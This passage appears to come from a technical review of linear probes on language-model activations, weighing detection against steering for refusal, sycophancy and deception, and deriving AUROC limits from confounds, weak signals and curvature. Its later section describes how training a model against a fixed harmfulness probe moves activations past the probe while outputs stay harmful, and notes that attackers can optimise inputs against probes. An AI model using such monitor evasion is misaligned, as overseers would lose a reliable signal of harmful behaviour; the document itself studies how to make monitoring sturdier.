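| Refusal, Mistral 7B | no reduction | no reduction at three of four checkpoints |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3 | less sycophancy | no effect |

In Gemma, the mean difference detected refusal well, yet removing it didn't stop the model from refusing. The author then deleted the direction in which activations varied most within the classes and recomputed the mean difference. Removing this corrected direction cut refusal by 17 points. The Mistral result shows less, because the post gives the mean difference there an AUROC of 0.49, and there is little reason to expect a direction that detects refusal no better than chance to control it. That figure also contradicts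 the post's statement that every direction reached at least 0.91.

According to the post, the original direction mixed the feature behind refusal with a confound such as formality or length, and removing that direction mostly deleted the confound. This can happen only if the test activations differ from those used to compute the means. Suppose refusal depends on the first coordinate, the second is a confound, and the class means differ by (2, 6). Removing the direction (2, 6) reduces this difference to (0, 0), so on prompts like the original ones, the average gap in the first coordinate disappears too. But a harmful prompt without the confound, at (2, 0), moves to (1.8, −0.6) and keeps 90% of its first coordinate.

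The post also says that the class mean is Bayes-optimal "only when classes have identical covariance". If this refers to the mean-difference direction, the condition is wrong. When Gaussian classes have equal covariances, the best direction is the linear discriminant's. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) proves that this direction is also best for AUROC. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 9, the mean difference made more errors than the linear discriminant even though the covariances were equal.

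Equal covariances aren't necessary either. If one class has covariance I and the other 4I, the mean difference is still the best linear direction, although the best boundary is a sphere. The problem in the post comes from the shape of the covariance within the classes. The post's remedy, which gives no weight to the most variable direction and treats all the others as equally variable, is a crude version of multiplying by Σ⁻¹.

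The post suggests using the corrected direction when its cosine with the original is below 0.80. This rule identified all 17 working directions among 22 cases and flagged the other five, but the author chose the cutoff using those same cases.

Removing a direction does change behaviour in some other experiments. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction from all 80 layers reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9, while removing a random direction reduced it to 19. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a truth probe's direction at one layer changed the model's behaviour on 18% of statements.

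In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and events. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. But steering the model by adding the mean difference made it refuse less often and invent more answers. The angle between the detecting and controlling directions doesn't predict such failures, because Galeone and colleagues found similar angles for behaviours that were easy to steer.

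The better method for detection or steering also depends on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the mean difference on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression was better at detection and the mean difference was better at steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy.

A direction can still be used in an alarm even if later layers don't use it, because the alarm only needs a signal that occurs with the behaviour. The theorem is about telling two classes apart and doesn't involve what later layers do with the activations. But a probe that relies on a confound will fail when harmful text no longer has that confound, and a removal test can give early warning of this.

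### Weak signals and curved surfaces

Hai and Li's theory covers probes that try to recover a demographic attribute, such as gender, from activations. Its variables are the separation Δ, the share α of texts that contain any sign of the attribute, the number of examples n, and the curvature κ and dimension of the surface near which the activations lie. Texts with a sign form two Gaussian classes with equal covariance. Those without one have the same covariance around the midpoint, and their labels are random. The highest possible AUROC is then

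α²Φ(Δ/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(Δ/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

When a probe compares a text from each class, both texts, one text or neither may contain a sign. If only 30% of the texts in each class contain one (α = 0.3), the AUROC is at most 0.755, even if the probe correctly ranks every pair with at least one sign, because it can only guess on the rest. Under the same assumptions, a classifier with a curved boundary can't exceed this limit either, because the activations don't contain the missing information.

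Hai and Li tested the formula on six models and four attributes. When every sentence contained a demographic word, the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. With α = 0.3 and 300 sentences, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the limit, as expected for probes with limited training data.

If only 30% of the texts labeled unsafe contain any sign of harm and the rest look just like safe text, no probe can exceed about 31% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

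Small samples make weak signals harder to interpret. With 300 sentences and highly separable classes, a probe has at most a 50% chance of a statistically significant result when α is about 5%, so an AUROC near 0.5 would not be evidence that the model lacks the information. Small samples can also make identical classes look separable. With 768 coordinates and 300 examples, the usual estimate of Δ for two identical classes was 3.24, which would imply an AUROC of 0.99. Estimating the mean difference separately on two halves of the data and combining the results brought this down to 0.50.

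Curvature can limit a linear probe's performance because the probe measures straight-line distance. On a sphere of radius 1, two opposite points are π apart along the surface but only 2 apart in a straight line. If the classes have a standard deviation of 1 along that line, the formula for a linear probe's AUROC gives at most about 0.92, however far apart they are along the surface. This is the least certain part of the theory for language models, because Hai and Li confirmed the limit only on simulated data. When the simulated noise spread in every direction, curved classifiers recovered almost none of the lost performance.

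*One axis and two features*, another forum post, describes a small text classifier that stores one feature in the sign of a projection and a second in its size. A linear probe misses the second feature. This case violates the equal-covariance assumption, because the classes differ in their spread along the axis and not in their means.

### What better data can fix

Training on more varied data can greatly improve a probe's recall. On Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench after training on one harmful dataset. Fomin's probe caught 91% after training on 16 other datasets, though it used a different classifier and a different token. But the same probe caught only 43% of HarmBench, and when Fomin left both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training, combined recall on the two fell from 71% to 45%. Much of the success on AdvBench apparently depended on having a similar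 dataset in training.

Matched controls remove specific shortcuts. In the example at the start of this section, a developer could add chatty unsafe prompts and terse safe ones until both styles were equally common in each class. Terseness would no longer separate the class means, and the discriminant would give it no weight. Its error rate on the original collections would rise from 1.3% to 15.9%, but its error rate on each of the four groups would be no higher than 15.9%.

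Syed and Yasaei saw a similar drop. Their probes reached 100% accuracy from length alone when the harmless controls were shorter than the malicious prompts, but between 87% and 99% when the lengths were matched. Bajwa and Poesio guarded against another shortcut, which is detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the reply agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them.

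Regular refitting helps when the model changes. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* examines training a model to lower a probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed during training, the activations shifted across its boundary, but the outputs remained largely harmful and a linear direction still encoded the harm. For Gaussian classes with Δ = 3, moving both classes three standard deviations towards the safe side would cut recall from 93% to 7%. The separation would still be 3, so a refitted probe would work as well as the old one did before the shift.

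Attackers can also optimise inputs against a probe, so its recall on ordinary harmful text may overstate the protection it gives.

These remedies do not rely on the Gaussian model, and they all work for logistic regression too. A discriminant is especially easy to refit because a developer can add new examples to the running totals used to compute its means and covariance. If the language model changes, however, the old totals no longer apply, and the developer has to record activations for the whole training set again.
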